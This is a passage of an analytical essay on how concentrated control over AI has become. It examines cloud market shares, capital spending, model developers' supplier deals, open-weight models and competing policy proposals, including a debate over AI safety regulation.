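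None of these writers measured the cost of switching. Luitse and van der Vlist and colleagues call it high, Hotz implies that it is low, and they are mostly talking about different things. The answer depends on what the customer has built:

| What the customer has built | What a move requires |
|---|---|
| Code that sends and receives text | Small changes, or almost none through a service like OpenRouter |
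| Prompts | Copying them and testing the results again, because models respond differently |
| A model adapted with the customer's own examples | Adapting the new model from the same examples, if the customer kept them |
| Databases, security and other software on one cloud | Moving or rebuilding much of the system |

The hospital could change the model that summarizes its notes with a modest amount of programming, though doctors would have to check the new summaries for errors. Moving its patient records and the software that uses them to another cloud would be a much larger project and could interrupt care.

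The hospital may not have to leave its cloud to change models, however. An Amazon customer can use Bedrock to replace Titan with Claude, so model developers can compete hard for the hospital's business while it remains just as dependent on Amazon. The hospital could reduce that dependence with an open-weight model, which it can run on its own machines or another company's, but it would then need chips and staff that it did not need when using the API.

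## Has control over AI become more concentrated since 2021?

Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about 63% of the world's cloud market when Luitse and Denkena published their article, and they hold about 61% now. The market has almost quadrupled, so their cloud revenue has grown greatly even though their share has not. The companies that build models have changed more. OpenAI and Anthropic have become very large businesses, and developers of freely downloadable models are now only months behind them.

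### The cloud and the building boom

Synergy Research Group, a market research company, estimates these shares every quarter. The 2021 figures come from ITPro's *Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead the cloud market*, the 2025 figures from Synergy's *Cloud Market Share Trends*, and the latest from Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026).

| Third quarter | Amazon | Microsoft | Google | Together | Whole market |
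|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 33% | 20% | 10% | 63% | $45 billion |
| 2025 | 29% | 20% | 13% | 63% | $107 billion |
| 2026 | 26% | 19% | 16% | 61% | $168 billion |

The 2025 shares seem to add up to 62% because of rounding. Synergy Research Group changed how it treats Microsoft, according to a footnote to its *Cloud Market Growth Surge Continues in Q3*, so a two-point difference from 2021 means little.

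Some published figures are higher. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*, gave the three companies 67% for the previous quarter. A fall of six points in three months is hard to believe, so the higher figure probably uses a narrower definition of the market. In 2021, for example, ITPro gave the same three companies 63% of all cloud spending but 70% of the public cloud, the part that any customer can rent.

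Competition authorities often measure concentration by squaring each company's share and adding up the results, which gives the largest companies extra weight. For these three companies alone, the sum fell from 1,589 in 2021 to 1,293 in 2026, because Amazon lost seven percentage points and Google gained six. The three are now more evenly matched, but cloud customers don't have much more choice outside them than they did in 2021.

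Newcomers include Elon Musk's SpaceX, which bought the AI company xAI this year and has 3% of the market, and Anthropic and the specialist provider CoreWeave, which have 2% each. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, told Haranas that many newcomers would find it very hard to make a profit, and he expects consolidation.

They will also have to keep up with very high capital spending. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, puts this year's figure at $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Google's parent Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. Together, the four could spend as much as $740 billion. In 2024, the four biggest spenders invested just over $200 billion, according to Fortune (2026).

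Oracle, which has 4% of the cloud market, is also building on a large scale. Together the five companies have committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported by Stanciuc (2026) in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*. Alphabet accounts for over $1 trillion of this, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier, and Meta for over $800 billion. The total combines short-term orders with leases of up to 30 years and includes some spending on things other than data centres.

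Very few companies can spend this much, which supports Luitse and Denkena's worry, but the spending may not bring them monopoly profits. Of the five companies in Quiroz-Gutierrez's count, which includes SpaceX but not Oracle, only Microsoft generated more cash from its operations in the third quarter than it spent on buildings and equipment. The research firm Gartner has warned that much of the investment may never pay off. A company that was sure of its customers would have little reason to build this fast, so the boom looks more like a race between a few rivals, though the winners may well charge high prices afterwards.

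### OpenAI, Anthropic and their suppliers

In 2024 it was still plausible to treat the leading model developers as branches of the cloud companies. *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI*, a report by the think tank Common Wealth, called OpenAI a Microsoft "satellite". Part of Microsoft's investment was credits for its own cloud, and Microsoft could build ChatGPT's technology into its software before competitors could. When OpenAI fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Microsoft offered to hire him and anyone else who left, and he was back in his job within five days.

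Much of the money also returned to Microsoft. The investments Common Wealth lists total $13 billion. OpenAI's server rentals have brought Microsoft more than $23 billion, according to internal documents cited in *Ookla*, an IEEE ComSoc blog post. The rental figure is revenue rather than profit, since Microsoft had to pay for the chips and electricity.

"Satellite" is a less accurate word now, because OpenAI and Anthropic have signed huge contracts with several cloud companies. IEEE ComSoc estimates that the two account for over $1 trillion of the major cloud companies' roughly $2 trillion in outstanding orders. If either developer failed, its suppliers would be left with the data centres they had built for it.

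Anthropic's securities filing of November 2, 2026, reported by Fortune that month, shows how large and financially exposed such a company can be. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, twelve times as much as a year earlier. It still made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power. It had also committed to spend about $895 billion in the future, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate.

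Anthropic has ordered computing power from several suppliers. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a guide for investors, lists a November 2025 deal in which Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed $30 billion to Microsoft's cloud. In April 2026 Anthropic made an agreement with Google and the chip company Broadcom for Google's AI chips. Two weeks later Amazon invested $5 billion, with up to $20 billion more to follow if Anthropic reached certain milestones. Anthropic has also agreed to use Nvidia chips at Colossus, the data centre built by xAI, which makes the rival chatbot Grok.

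Having several suppliers does protect Anthropic against any one of them. If Amazon raised its prices, Anthropic could move some of its work to Google after changing the code written for Amazon's chips. InterCapital, an investment firm, says this flexibility is real but points out that Anthropic owes a fixed computing bill whatever it earns from customers. Under one of the contracts InterCapital describes, either Anthropic or the supplier can leave at 90 days' notice.

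Buying from several suppliers has made Anthropic less dependent on each one, but it still depends on them as a group, and spreading its orders helps much less when computing power is scarce everywhere. In the third quarter, Anthropic had all these suppliers and still paid so much for short-term capacity that it made a loss. Three of them, Google, Amazon and xAI, also develop competing models. Anthropic's main alternatives to Nvidia's chips come from Google and Amazon, so reducing its reliance on the dominant chip maker makes it more dependent on the dominant cloud companies.

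### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models are the best evidence against growing concentration. The first free model of the same size as GPT-3 came out about two years after it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on the market.

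The two periods are not strictly comparable, because one depends on a model's size and the other on test scores, and a model can do better on tests than in daily use. But the difference is large, and it matters for the claim that big technology companies are rentiers, since rents depend on customers having no good alternative. A developer with a three-month lead can still charge more for its newest model but cannot charge much for last year's, because customers can get something as good without paying for a licence.

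They do have to pay for the hardware. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fill 1,000 gigabytes. Just holding it in memory would take thirteen chips with 80 gigabytes each, while the typical academic researcher in the 2024 survey could use about four chips. A large company or a government could run such a model for its staff, but a hospital would probably choose a smaller one or rent the machines.

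A hospital that runs an open-weight model on rented machines can move it from one cloud company to another, but the most convenient host is likely to be the one it already uses. Common Wealth argues that large technology companies have used open source to their own advantage in this way. When Meta released its Llama models, outside developers improved them without pay and built products around Meta's technology.

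In Raschka's figures, the best American open-weight model is Amazon's Ergo, which is about six months behind the closed models. Amazon can give Ergo away and still earn money when customers run it on Amazon's servers. Open-weight models therefore weaken the developers of closed models much more than they weaken the cloud companies, which they may even help by making AI cheaper to use.

The leading open-weight models also bring in another source of control, the Chinese government. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, describe how China has required AI-generated content to reflect "socialist core values" since August 2023. Chinese chatbots such as DeepSeek refuse to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. American models face such pressure too. Ball and Hackemann report that Musk announced changes to Grok's answers on political subjects and that its tone shifted soon afterwards. A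 user with enough computing power and expertise can retrain a downloaded model to remove some of these restrictions. Customers of a closed model can't do this without the developer's permission, which is a good reason to want several strong models from different owners.

### Domination or collaboration?

The economist Cecilia Rikap thinks control has become more concentrated than the market shares suggest. *The Rulers* (Rikap, 2026) draws on 112 interviews and describes Amazon, Microsoft and Google as "cloud hegemons". In Rikap's account, large companies like Disney and Walmart depend on these three to use AI, and states have lost some of their core functions to them. According to Jacobin's review, *The Cloud Cartel Has Created a Global Rentier Economy*, Rikap believes the three can control "nearly every organization and nation" that relies on digital technologies such as AI.

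Common Wealth makes a similar case in more detail. It compares the cloud to a restaurant franchise, where the brand's owner sets the rules for restaurants it doesn't own and takes part of their income. By January 2023, Amazon's cloud marketplace had 6,783 registered partners, and 2,374 companies offered only one computing service there. Most of these small sellers earned all their revenue through Amazon, which set the rules and charged them a fee on sales. Common Wealth calls start-ups in this position "endless rent payers".

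A language model's parameters stay fixed while customers use it. The model improves only if the company collects suitable data and trains it again, which contracts may forbid. "The great Transformer" is therefore mistaken to argue that the more the cloud companies lend out their models, the more data the models process and the better they become. Small sellers depend on Amazon even without this effect.

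In *Cloud Capitalism and the AI Transition*, Tan and Thelen (2025) argue that cloud companies treat other firms differently than the older platform companies did. The older companies owned few physical assets, served consumers and dominated the businesses that used their platforms. A ride-hailing company, for example, can set its drivers' fares without owning a car. Cloud companies own many buildings and machines, sell to other companies and, in Tan and Thelen's view, collaborate with their partners. But Tan and Thelen argue that a handful of cloud companies still form a "choke point" in the economy, and that the race to build more general AI has strengthened the drive for scale.

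The two accounts fit different companies. A company with $17 billion in quarterly revenue and contracts with several clouds can bargain, and its suppliers need its orders to fill their data centres. "Collaboration" describes that relationship fairly well. A start-up that sells one product through Amazon's marketplace has almost nothing to bargain with. Common Wealth concedes that larger companies are exploring alternatives but insists that start-ups have "no way out".

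Rikap's broader claim needs a different kind of evidence. The 65% market share reported in Jacobin's review shows that many companies buy from the three, but Walmart may depend on a supplier without taking orders from it. Evidence of control would be cases in which a cloud company made a customer act against its own interests and the customer could not leave. Such cases are easier to imagine for small sellers, whose fees and rules Amazon sets, than for Walmart or a national government. Tan and Thelen's term "choke point" is more careful because it describes a power the companies could use, without implying that they use it everywhere.

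### Competition, public computing and "regulatory capture"

These distinctions affect what governments should do. If the main problem is a lack of competing models, the market has already solved much of it. But if the main problem is the infrastructure, a government could encourage ten model developers and all of them might still rent from the same three companies. Marciniak (2026) makes this point about Europe in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, arguing that a variety of products can coexist with "concentrated infrastructural power".

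According to Marciniak, the European Commission's 2024 analysis of competition in generative AI identified partnerships, cloud services and access to essential inputs as possible sources of market power. Partnerships are difficult for competition authorities to address because merger rules apply most clearly when one company buys another. Common Wealth argues that Microsoft gained from investing in OpenAI without acquiring it, partly because this drew less attention from regulators.

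Ramzanali (2025) would regulate cloud infrastructure directly to encourage competition, drawing on experience in other industries. Marciniak considers competition policy necessary but insufficient, because a hospital may need protection long before it can change suppliers. If a provider suspends the hospital's account, a right to an explanation and a prompt review would help sooner than a court case about market power, which could take years.

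Governments could also provide computing power themselves. Common Wealth's *US Big Tech and the US Government* proposes that they jointly build an alternative to the commercial cloud and use public purchasing to steer technology towards public needs. The cost is a serious obstacle. According to Jacobin, most companies and even states that tried to bypass the big three gave up because of the expense and the risk of falling behind. To match Amazon, a public system would have to compete with $220 billion of investment this year alone.

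A smaller system could still be worth having. Marciniak wants universities to have enough capacity to test companies' claims without depending on those companies. That takes much less computing power than training a leading model, especially when researchers can download a model only three months behind the best. A smaller system would make independent criticism easier, though it would do little to reduce cloud companies' power over businesses.

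The argument over concentration also extends to AI safety law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory risk assessments and outside testing for leading AI companies, with evaluators working inside them. Under the plan, the government could block risky training, and companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself.

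There are grounds for suspicion. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies that the rules would cover, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed his call for a slowdown in September. A company of Anthropic's size can also pay for risk assessments and outside tests far more easily than a new competitor can.

The waiting period is harder to explain as self-interest. It would fall on the companies with the strongest models and give others time to catch up. Its 90-day maximum is about as long as the lead Raschka measured over the best open-weight model. The rules are also meant for frontier companies, not for a start-up that adapts someone else's model. Much would depend on where the law set the threshold. Training a model of any given ability keeps getting cheaper, so a fixed threshold would cover more and more small developers.

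Sacks's charge also leaves out the government's own interests. Ball and Hackemann warn that states can use AI rules to promote approved views, and they describe how the Trump administration has pressured companies to change their models. A power to block training could protect the public from a dangerous system, but an administration could also use it against a company it disliked. Independent evaluators and a right to appeal would make it harder for either a company or a government to abuse the rules.
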